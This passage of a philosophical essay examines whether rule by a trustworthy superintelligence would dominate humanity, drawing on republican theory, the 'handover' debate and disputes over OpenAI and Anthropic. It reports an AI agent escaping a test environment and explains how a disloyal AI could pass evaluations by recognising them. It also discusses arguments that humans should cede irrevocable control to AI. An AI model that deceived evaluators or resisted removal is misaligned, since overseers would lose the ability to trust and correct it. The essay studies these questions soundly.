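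Better explanations might not help. Courts in Wisconsin have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, and its developer kept the workings secret. Judges could presumably have understood the program if the company had disclosed how it worked. A superintelligence might disclose everything and its overseers still not understand it, because its reasoning involves steps that no human mind can follow.

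Rost also doubts that the AI's job would stay limited. Legislatures that saw it do well would give it more to do, and in a crisis people would want it to exceed its mandate and would approve afterwards. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague. An AI appointed to monitor a treaty could end up running the food supply through a series of lawful votes.

One might object that Rost guarantees the result by taking standards from democratic theory and applying them to something he has defined as far beyond its citizens' abilities. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely satisfy the one for accountability. This shows that the standards can be met. But his verdict on domination does follow almost directly from the definition, since an agent that can outmatch every check has unchecked power. The remaining dispute is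 over how bad unchecked power is when the agent that has it is reliably good.

### A ruler with a reliably good character

The kindly master is human, so he may go bankrupt and have his creditors sell the slave, or leave his estate to a cruel son. Some of our horror at the slave's position is fear about what will happen to him. But an AI might have no heirs or creditors, and its character might have stayed the same for ten thousand years. If the chance that it will ever abuse anyone is one in a trillion, is its power still arbitrary?

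Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose *Rule by Automation* (2022) Hamilton discusses, argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and don't get hungry or proud. The first reason suits a formula for approving loans much better than a superintelligence that makes plans and chooses between them. Even for the formula, Sparks and Jayaram require that citizens share influence over the bank's officials equally, so that a customer refused a loan can contest the result and the formula doesn't just carry out its creators' wishes.

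A republican will reply that good character is not a check on power. If the law allows a husband to lock up his wife, he has that power over her even if he would never use it. The example is a strong argument for changing the law. But one reason to change it is that lawmakers can't tell the decent husbands from the others, and that reason disappears if there is only one ruler and everyone knows its character.

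The AI's superior knowledge does not by itself entitle it to rule, either. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert is entitled to be the boss. For example, a nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to take away his dinner.

It matters a lot whether the AI reliably does what is best for the townspeople or what they decide, even when they decide badly. Suppose they vote to recall the probes on their way to other stars. An AI devoted to their welfare would ignore the vote if the probes were good for them, so they would still have a master. One that follows their decisions would recall the probes. This second AI comes much closer to what Pettit wants, though it could in principle stop obeying. But if it carries out the townspeople's decisions, they are no longer irrelevant.

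So a ruler's benevolence removes most of what makes domination frightening, though the domination remains. Little of what is frightening may be left if the ruler is hidden, like Tegmark's "protector god", because people who don't know they have a ruler won't flatter it or fear it. Suppose two worlds each have a protector god, but only one of the gods would withdraw if people found out and asked it to. They never do, and everybody's life is the same in both worlds. The world where the ruler would leave seems better to live in, but it would be strange to say that the other had suffered a disaster comparable to extinction.

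Pettit describes freedom from domination as the supreme political value in the republican tradition. Anyone who ranks it that high may think that a free but poor humanity is better off than a rich one with a master. People have accepted great hardship to be rid of foreign rulers. But most of them also expected those rulers to treat them badly, so we can't infer from their sacrifices what they would have given up to escape a ruler who was sure to treat them well.

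### Is anyone free by this standard?

Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Twenty of your neighbours could burn down your house. The police might stop them, but a larger group could overpower the police, and a large enough part of the population could overthrow the courts and the constitution. Only people's own choices prevent this. If a power to interfere at will is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated by some coalition that might form.

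If Simpson is right, it seems unfair to condemn rule by AI for failing a standard that no society meets. But a coalition has to form before it can act. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The probability that they all go along is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real people influence one another, so the true probability could be much higher, but every extra recruit is another chance for the plot to fail. A superintelligence with its own machines doesn't need recruits. A republican can therefore say that only an agent that is already organised and able to act dominates people, and that a crowd that might one day become such an agent does not.

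This reply creates a problem for the republican. If the need for recruits matters because it makes interference less likely, then a superintelligence with a one-in-a-trillion chance of abusing anyone is safer than any human neighbourhood. To keep objecting to the AI, the republican has to say that having an organised master is bad in itself, however unlikely the master is to do harm. That view is defensible, but it makes the complaint about the townspeople's position in relation to the AI rather than about anything the AI might do to them.

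### Being beneath someone

Niko Kolodny bases the complaint entirely on that relation. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people can object to being set beneath someone who has greater power or authority over them or commands more regard. A butler might have perfect legal protection against mistreatment and still be his employer's inferior. But the neighbours who could burn down your house are not your superiors, because each of them could equally become the victim of a coalition that included you. Simpson's argument therefore does little to weaken Kolodny's view.

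Kolodny doesn't condemn all hierarchies. They are less objectionable if people can easily leave them, if they cover only certain times or tasks, or if everyone has an equal say over the people in charge. A nurse takes orders from a consultant only at work, for example, and they have equal votes in elections. None of this is true for the townspeople, because the AI is above them in everything, for as long as they live, and controls anywhere they could move to.

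But Kolodny is writing about inferiority to other *persons*. A mountain that blocks every road out of a valley is not the superior of the people who live there. The townspeople have a superior if the AI is somebody, but if it has no experiences and no point of view, they arguably have none and just live in unusual surroundings. Consciousness in the machines therefore makes the townspeople's inferiority worse, even though it makes the loss of the galaxies easier to accept, since someone is enjoying them.

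The AI might also end the hierarchies among humans. Pettit's examples of people with power over others include employers, spouses and local bullies, and republicans have always wanted a state strong enough to protect people from such private power. A superintelligence could do that far better than any police force. The townspeople might be the first humans who were truly one another's equals, although they would all have the same master. A woman who now lives in fear of a violent husband and has no say in her government could reasonably think this a great improvement.

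### A ruler that people chose

Perhaps it would make a difference if people had chosen the AI. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo criticises "handover", the deliberate transfer of ultimate control over society from humans to an AI judged trustworthy. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would consent to it. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a superintelligence wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once such a machine existed. On his account, nobody would ask most people for their consent.

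Consent seems less important than revocability, though. A large majority of the world might vote for handover in a referendum. Their grandchildren would have had no vote, as is true of every constitution. An American born in 2000 never agreed to the one written in 1787, but she shares in the power to amend it. Consent without such a power doesn't prevent domination, since a man who chooses his master and sells himself into slavery is still a slave.

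Rost points out that a formal right to override an AI is useless if people can't exercise it in practice. To dismiss the AI, the townspeople would first have to notice that something had gone wrong. That would be hard if they judged it by figures on health and happiness and only the AI could tell whether those figures still measured what they cared about. They would then have to enforce their decision even though the AI could stop them. They would also have to manage without it, which would be difficult if nobody remembered how to run a hospital.

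Rost compares a ruling superintelligence to the dictators of the Roman republic, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. A superintelligence would step down only if it chose to.

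If people really could dismiss the AI, it would not dominate them, any more than a lawyer dominates a client who can fire her. They also would not count as permanently disempowered under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, because they would have a realistic way to regain their influence. The republican complaint thus allows people to leave a great deal to machines, including most of the daily work of government. It does apply to the handover Teslo describes, in which people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose defence of handover she discusses, replies that government is a service, which would make its quality more important than who provides it. Teslo also worries about how people would remain useful to one another, but they could stop being useful even under a government they controlled.

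### Which people should stay in control?

Two recent statements of the case for human control come from OpenAI, which builds and sells some of the most capable AI systems. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, published *The Silent Consensus* (2026) in November, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's. He adapted it from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told his audience that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines increasingly run companies and governments. He said people in the industry accept this future because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he added.

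Ball's evidence against inevitability is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus would have predicted. He argues that someone who heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do would have expected far more unemployment. That is a fair point about jobs but weak evidence about power, because people can keep their jobs while machines take over more and more decisions. The consensus is also mainly about systems more capable than today's.

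Ball also said what would prove him wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". That would bear on whether people can stay in charge, but not on whether they should. A republican would say that humans outcompeted by machines had lost their freedom, and would still value that freedom. The republican ideal is also less demanding than Ball's "primacy", which suggests that humans should be on top. Pettit requires only that nobody has a master, so humans and AI systems that could each hold the other in check would satisfy his ideal.

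On 30 November OpenAI made an argument close to Rost's in *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also signed. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match what its makers or people generally want, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman are therefore saying that good goals are not enough, and Pettit would say the same of a master's kindness.

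Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each threshold. They would tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor the models' behaviour. Such limits address the republican complaint more directly than alignment does, because if the gap in capability stays small enough for people to follow what an AI is doing, they may still be able to contest it.

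In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's planning a person could follow. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

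OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The company says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would place similar burdens on its rivals. The same statement calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which is OpenAI's business. This doesn't make the argument about control wrong, and a company that wanted only to sell more AI would be unlikely to say that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. But OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to want someone other than the companies to set and enforce the limits.

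It also matters which people remain in control. If a superintelligence obeyed the executives of a single company, humans would control it, but almost everyone in the town would still have a master. By Pettit's standard, the townspeople would be no freer under a kind chief executive than under a kind machine. Hamilton already sees this kind of domination in social media and advertising. The companies' algorithms can influence what people think and how elections go, and states struggle to hold the companies to account because they operate across so many borders and change their products so quickly. OpenAI's answer is that competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. Being able to switch companies has some value, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what the companies do together.

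## The case for letting a trustworthy AI govern

Some people who care a great deal about human welfare would still choose to live under an AI they could never remove from power. Their best-known defender is Scott Alexander, who published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Alexander thinks critics confuse two different ideas. Successionism, the view that AI should inherit the future from humanity, accepts the loss of human interests, and Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Supporters of handover still put human interests first but think aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

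### Government as a service

Alexander treats the state as a provider of services, such as courts, roads and protection from crime. People already let machines provide many services, and nobody feels conquered when software calculates a tax refund. On this view, if a machine could also write the budget and settle lawsuits better than people can, people would have no good reason to keep doing those jobs themselves. Alexander compares the wish to have one's own kind in charge with nationalism. If a town had to choose between a corrupt mayor born there and an honest one from abroad, most of us would think it narrow-minded to insist on the local one. Alexander's opponents have to explain why species should matter when nationality doesn't.

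One explanation is that the foreign mayor still has to stand for re-election, so the example changes who governs but not the voters' power to dismiss him. Someone who objects to having any master would object just as much to a human dictator, so the charge of nationalism doesn't apply to her. The charge is a better reply to people who want humans to rule because they are human.

Calling government a service also obscures how hard it is to leave. Someone who dislikes her bank can move her money, but she can't stop dealing with her government unless she emigrates. If a superintelligence ran every country, even emigrating wouldn't free her from it. People put up with a government's monopoly on force partly because they can change who controls it.

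In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou accepts the charge of partiality but argues that parents are right to put their children first and humans are right to put people first. But this supports caring more about people's interests, which Alexander's version of handover already does. It doesn't require people to govern, just as a mother who puts her son first will let a surgeon operate on him instead of trying it herself.

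The strongest support for Alexander's position is the record of human government. In the twentieth century, governments starved or shot tens of millions of their own subjects, and several now have enough nuclear weapons to kill far more. A ruling AI would only have to be better than the people who would otherwise rule, and over a few thousand years some of those people will be very bad.

### Five kinds of handover

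Teslo complains that it is hard to find a concrete account of what handover would look like in practice. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Alexander offers five versions, which Parekh lists in order: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names borrow from human politics. Taken at face value, they imply very different answers to the questions of who decides what and whether people could take power back:

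- Kemalist AI: The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. It removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980, then let civilians govern again. An AI in this role would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only to protect certain fixed principles. Voters could replace their government but not its guardian.
- President Claude: Claude is the AI model made by the company Anthropic. A president runs the executive from day to day, but under a constitution, alongside a legislature and for a limited term. If an AI held the office on those conditions, people could vote it out.
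- Parliament of Angels: A parliament divides power among many members, who have to persuade one another. With benevolent AI systems in the seats, no single system could impose its will. People could take power back only if they still chose the members or could dissolve the assembly.
- Night Watchman: Political philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. A night-watchman AI would decide very little. But it would have to be stronger than anyone who might want to break the peace, so people probably couldn't remove it.
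- God: The AI would decide everything, including its own direction.

How much an AI decides is therefore separate from whether people can remove it. An AI president might make thousands of decisions a day and still leave office when its term ends. An AI night watchman might go a century without interfering with anyone, but people could never remove it. Someone who worries about permanent disempowerment should prefer the president, while someone who mainly wants to be left alone might prefer the watchman.

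Teslo and Parekh both think Alexander likes the "God" version best, though Teslo says only that he "seems to" favour it. In the passage she quotes, he imagines that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

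This may not amount to total surrender. If self-government is an important part of a good human life, a wise and benevolent AI would know that, and might respond to the request by giving most decisions back. Zhou opposes handover, but hopes that if it happens anyway, the machine might remember what people wrote about wanting to run their own affairs and "hand the pen right back". If self-government turned out to matter less than people think, the AI would presumably keep the decisions, and on Alexander's assumptions it would be right to. So anyone who expects a fully aligned AI to rule in a way people would hate is doubting that it is fully aligned. The republican can still object that people would govern themselves only with the AI's permission.

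### When refusing costs lives

Another argument for handing control to AI is that people die because humans make worse decisions than machines would. Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) describes this argument in *Scoop*, an article on views inside Anthropic. On this view, AI will at some point be demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases, preventing disasters and keeping people from harming themselves, and refusing to hand over control will then be irrational or even unethical.

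Proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. The example suits their case because a bad driver can kill other people as well as herself, so she can't defend her choice to drive by saying that it is her own life. Similarly, if a health minister insists on planning the response to an epidemic himself when a machine would save 10,000 more people, those people die because he wanted to stay in charge.

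This argument is hard to answer for driving and epidemics. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and a city can take the cars off the road if it changes its mind. An AI that plans vaccination campaigns would save almost as many lives even if parliament could switch it off next year. Permanent control saves more lives only when people would otherwise wrongly overrule the AI or shut it down.

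People could often be wrong to overrule a trustworthy AI. Voters might reject a vaccine in the middle of an epidemic, or a president might launch a nuclear attack against the AI's advice. The power to overrule the AI would also be the most sought-after power in politics, since whoever captured it would command a superintelligence. It would protect people from the AI only while decent people held it, so a supporter of handover can say that the only way to keep it from a future dictator is to make sure that nobody has it.

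Keeping people from harming themselves is different from preventing epidemics. Mountaineers and smokers know roughly what they risk, but an AI good enough at saving lives might stop them anyway. Mills reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said people will often want to keep control of a decision that a machine would make better. In effect, he concedes that saving lives doesn't always settle who should decide.

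### The dispute about Anthropic

Mills published her article on 25 November 2026, and the debate that followed confused what people had said with what others said they thought. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees agree that people will end up safely giving authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases this would be better than fighting to keep it. She attributed the argument that refusal is unethical to "Amodei and others" but didn't quote him making it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

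The article also collected public statements by Amodei. In February he told the *New York Times* that people will really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He told CBS the same month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values.

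Amodei answered within hours. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes him as saying it was absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He said that his essays constantly stress "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes handing governance over to AI and thinks people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". For tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software, he thinks that giving AI more freedom is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he also said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job disruption or AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

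Amodei's denial doesn't contradict most of the original report. The headline was about surrendering free will, but the first sentence made a far weaker claim, about surrendering "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the framing uncharitable at best and points out that he hands over some decision-making power whenever he uses an AI to write code. Amodei was also describing his own views, so some of his employees may still favour handover.

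Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei secretly favours letting AI govern too, based on his writing and on much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, spoke in a 2025 interview of a coming "handoff", which Parekh takes as a sign that Brown expects one, though that wouldn't mean he wants it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the idea. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's plans, checked Amodei's denial against his earlier public statements and found them consistent.

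The closest thing Mowshowitz found to contrary evidence was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He doubts the slide got full corporate approval, and Amodei wasn't the one speaking. The phrase is also an odd description of handing over control, since a box is meant to contain the god.

Amodei's statements therefore support Williams only weakly. The better criticism is that Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks will be hard to keep. Driving a car is a task, but deciding who gets how much money is close to the centre of what governments do, and in his 2024 essay he imagined AI systems doing it. An AI could also gain one task after another, like the treaty monitor in Rost's example, until ministers had nothing left to decide. Amodei needs to explain when tasks add up to governance.

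Lovely has a different objection. He says Amodei can't appeal to democracy while building machines that replace people, because no one voted for companies to build them and no one would if given the chance. This is partly unfair, because elected governments could stop the companies and haven't. But if democratic consent matters as much as Amodei says, it should matter before the machines exist as well as after.

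Rival executives have readily taken the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "top AI executives" in the original report was mostly a veiled reference to OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for the same customers.

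### How could anyone know that the AI was trustworthy?

Alexander's case depends on people first establishing that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doesn't see how they ever could. The obvious method is to test its behaviour. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that the AI is disloyal, and we give it 100 tests that a loyal AI would always pass. If a disloyal AI has a 5% chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others, it will pass all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the AI passes them all, the chance that it is disloyal falls from 10% to about 1 in 1,500.

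But a disloyal superintelligence would know that people were deciding whether to give it power, and it would have a strong incentive to behave well until they did. If it can recognise the tests, its chance of giving itself away is zero, and the 10% stays at 10% after 100 tests or a million. We don't know whether the tests could catch a clever liar, and the result depends almost entirely on that.

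The record of self-driving cars is better evidence, because a car does the same job in a test as in ordinary traffic. No test of an AI that people can still switch off shows what it will do when they can't. Researchers might get around this by examining how the system works inside instead of relying on how it acts. But they would have to be sure they had understood the mind of something much cleverer than they are, or trust other AI systems to examine it for them.

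Human rulers are no easier to verify. Voters have often elected people who turned out to be tyrants. But tyrants grow old, and they need soldiers and officials who may desert them. We tolerate poor methods for choosing human rulers because the mistakes eventually end. We would need a far better method for choosing an AI that could not be removed. "To our own satisfaction" is a worrying standard, since people who have spent years and a great deal of money building a machine may be easily satisfied.

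### Whose values, and what happens to those who refuse?

Even if the tests work and the AI would do exactly what humanity wants, someone still has to determine what that is. One old proposal in AI safety is to have the AI work out our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou replies that nobody has such a volition, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control, with no single will for a machine to discover and carry out.

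A group may have no collective preference even when each member knows exactly what they want. Suppose a third of humanity would most like to leave the Moon bare, with a giant telescope there as their second choice and a city as their last. Another third prefers the telescope, then the city, then the bare Moon. The last third prefers the city, then the bare Moon, then the telescope. Two-thirds of people then prefer a bare Moon to a telescope, two-thirds prefer a telescope to a city, and two-thirds prefer a city to a bare Moon. Whichever option the AI chooses, most people would prefer one of the others, so it needs a rule beyond majority preference, and someone has to pick that rule.

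Democracies have this problem too, but the losers can try again at the next election. Zhou objects that a permanent settlement has permanent losers, and he thinks they are right to reject their own disempowerment. He writes "I do not consent" and concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone.

The Night Watchman version partly answers this. An AI that only prevented violence and fraud wouldn't need a view about the Moon, and people with different values could live by them in different places. But it would still have to decide what counts as violence. That would mean taking sides in disputes over whether abortion or the slaughter of animals is violence, and whether parents may refuse medical treatment for a child.

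The AI might offer Zhou and others who refused its rule a territory of their own, where they could hold elections and never hear from it. But it could hardly let them build a second superintelligence, which might attack everybody else. They would therefore have less power than the AI, and would keep their land and privacy only because it allowed them to. This would be a generous offer to someone who mainly wants to live without machines. But Zhou wants people to keep deciding the future of their species, so he would see it as a defeat, even if he lived comfortably.

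### Can one generation decide for the rest?

People might solve the problem of consent by limiting how long it lasts. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, by which time about half of the adults alive when it was passed would have died. A handover of power to an AI could expire in the same way unless voters renewed it. This would work quite well for President Claude, but not for God or a Night Watchman whose job was to outlast everyone who might want to remove it.

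A generation that permanently hands power to an AI makes that decision for its children too, whereas if it refuses, they can still hand over power later. This is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who thinks the AI is probably trustworthy.

If Alexander is right about how well the AI would govern, delaying its rule would mean more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would save six million more lives a year as a ruler than as an adviser, but that there is a 1% chance it would ruin the lives of all eight billion people. Ten more years of study would mean 60 million more deaths. If the study removed the risk entirely, it would also spare an expected 80 million people from ruin, so the delay would be worthwhile. A fifteen-year delay would mean 90 million more deaths and would not be worthwhile if only people alive today count. If later generations count as well, a bad ruler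 that can't be removed could ruin billions more lives every century, so people should be willing to wait much longer.

### What is the alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but as far as he can tell, every other plan for a world with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He says most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but they have no other solution. They talk vaguely about doing something democratic and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser AI systems, will work it out later.

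The computer scientist Boaz Barak has tried to describe an alternative. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones, which never become capable enough to endanger the world. Barak agrees that on the current path, people will quickly lose control instead. His plan requires a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability have the same problem.

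Competition is the main reason to expect human control to be unstable. If two hostile countries both require their generals to approve every military decision, the first to let its AI act without approval can respond in seconds while the other waits for its generals, so the other will soon do the same. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that although a handoff is easy to oppose in principle, organisations that bet on AI have done best for decades and end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals were.

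If that is right, refusing a deliberate handover may only mean that power passes by accident to whichever systems were fastest, without anyone having checked whether they are trustworthy. Alexander's plan looks cautious by comparison.

But the same competition would spoil a deliberate handover. Each country would fear that the other would finish first, so neither would spend ten extra years testing its AI. To hand over power safely, they would have to trust each other enough to stop racing while they studied the AI, and agree on which AI should govern. Countries that could do this could probably also agree not to build a superintelligence yet, the one alternative Mowshowitz considers stable enough to take seriously.

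## Whether people need to matter

A doctor in the town may have no political complaint. She trusts whoever governs, lives as she likes and expects to reach 150. But no patient has needed her since machines began diagnosing every illness sooner and more accurately than she can. Her neighbour, a physicist, spends his days rediscovering results that he could have looked up. Both are rich and free, but she is no longer useful and he has no chance of discovering anything new. They may also feel that it no longer matters whether humans exist.

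### Value, importance and causal impact

People have long felt similarly insignificant when looking at the night sky. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) argues that this feeling is about importance, and that philosophers who treat it as a worry about value confuse the two. Intrinsic value depends only on what a thing is like in itself, so an hour of agony is equally bad in a small closet and in a vast empty hall. Importance depends on what else there is. A stain on your suit may deserve some attention on an ordinary day, but none when you have just witnessed a terrible accident.

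In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane defines a thing's importance as the difference it makes to the total value in some domain, compared with the other things in that domain. In his example, if Shakespeare had died young, the playwright Ben Jonson would be a far more important figure in English literature, even if Jonson had written the same plays and influenced the same people.

Conscious machines could overshadow humanity as Shakespeare overshadowed Jonson. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the lives in the town are worth 100 and nothing else in the universe has any value. The machines then create lives worth 999,900 elsewhere. The town's share of all value falls from 100% to 0.01%, but its lives are still worth 100. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (Lovett and Riedener, 2019) gives the name Proportionalism to the view that a thing's importance depends on this share.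 On that view, it would be fitting to care much less about the town.

Kahane does think that humanity would lose some value of another kind if it were not the only intelligent life. An antique statue is more valuable if few others like it survive, and intelligent life is more precious if it exists on only one planet. The townspeople would lose that added value, though their friendships and pleasures would be as good as before.

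Importance also differs from causal power. The philosopher David Benatar argues that humans are cosmically insignificant because nothing they do has any effect beyond Earth. Kahane replies by imagining a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Using it would have an enormous effect on the universe but make nothing better or worse, so its user wouldn't matter any more than before. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, Kafka would have had far less influence, but in Kahane's view he would still have been an extraordinarily important writer.

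This has an odd consequence for the town. If the machines fill the other galaxies with worthless factories, and there are no aliens, then Earth has the only valuable things in the universe, and the townspeople are hugely important even though they can't stop a single factory. If the machines build a magnificent conscious civilisation instead, the townspeople hardly matter on that scale. But it would be perverse to hope for the factories. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, a later paper on why people want to be important, Kahane says a scientist may reasonably wish to be the one who cures cancer, but it would be vicious to want nobody to cure it unless she does.

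In the same paper, he argues that importance can be good for the person who has it, if it comes from her own agency and she has changed things for the better. Bill Clinton's life may have become more meaningful in some ways since he left the White House, but we would understand if he felt a deep loss. But few people have that much importance to lose. Each of us is already one of about eight billion, and most of us have no realistic chance of mattering to world history. A child's fever will still be the most important event of the week for her family, whatever superintelligent machines do elsewhere.

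If superintelligence reduced only humanity's cosmic importance, most people could probably bear it. Losing their importance in a hospital or a family, where they matter now, would be harder.

### An extra lion

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a complaint of this more local kind about the Culture, the society in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman name Banks's fiction as their preferred reading. The Culture's citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and have everything they could reasonably want. Superintelligences called Minds run their ships and cities.

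Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he doesn't obviously need them. Yudkowsky says Lewis should have left Aslan out and let the children lead the armies themselves. He then asks whether readers would prefer the Culture without its Minds if health, wealth and freedom stayed the same. Anyone who says yes is admitting that having the Minds is a drawback, even if it is one worth accepting.

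He objects to human-level people having to share a playing field with superintelligences, because "the humans need to be needed". He doesn't object to greater minds existing elsewhere. He supposes the universe already has many, far away, and would like people to grow into Minds themselves over time.

Banks saw the problem too, and had his citizens justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this justification fails because a Mind could do the same work better and faster, and because the Culture might one day run out of people to rescue. A later forum post, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, similarly calls the humans' special missions a sham, since the Minds could build avatars that do better than any of the human characters.

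Yudkowsky proposes making the first superintelligence without consciousness, if possible, and letting existing people decide how quickly to grow and what other minds to create. One commenter on his post doubted that this would keep people on an equal footing, because among billions of people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately and will then overshadow everyone else. The others could prevent this only by limiting how intelligent a person may become, which the commenter considered too much to ask just to protect their self-esteem.

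It is also unclear how far a superintelligence should stay out of people's way. The physicist might be grateful if it kept its results from him, as someone doing a crossword is glad not to see the answers. But the doctor's patients would not want it to wait while she tried first. People often feel most needed when someone else is ill or in danger, which is when it would be cruel for the machine to hold back.

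### A life of games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid employment because he thinks such work is bad for most people most of the time. But he also warns that automation could block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of well-being.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) describes a paradox. Technology good enough to free people from dull jobs will probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the most satisfying things people do. Danaher considers whether people could keep up by merging with machines, but he thinks the technology might not arrive in time and might only draw people back into work. He suggests that they instead withdraw into a life made up largely of games, with plenty of time for family and friends.

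Danaher borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Danaher adds that success in a game must serve no higher purpose. Many old crafts nearly qualify as games already, since nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword anymore.

Danaher gives several reasons to think that people could flourish this way. A blacksmith who doesn't have to sell his swords can make each one as well as he knows how. People can be brave or honest only in some particular activity, and that activity can be a game. People without employers or clients to please can also live more as they choose, even if they choose to be idle.

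An obvious objection is that this is a lesser life than one spent curing diseases. Danaher replies that different lives offer different mixtures of goods, which we can't easily rank. He also thinks people may have a duty to withdraw from important work if machines do it better, for the same reason that a health minister should let a machine plan for an epidemic. But a duty to stop doesn't show that people would lose nothing by stopping, since duties sometimes require real sacrifices.

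Games may not be safe from machines either. Zhou describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible using software. The friend had never run the game, but he set a world record after a couple of days of prompting. It was one of several experiences that made Zhou think, "I don't want this". The record had no practical use before Claude, so nothing important depended on it by Danaher's definition. Yet a record seems to mean less if a newcomer can set one so easily.

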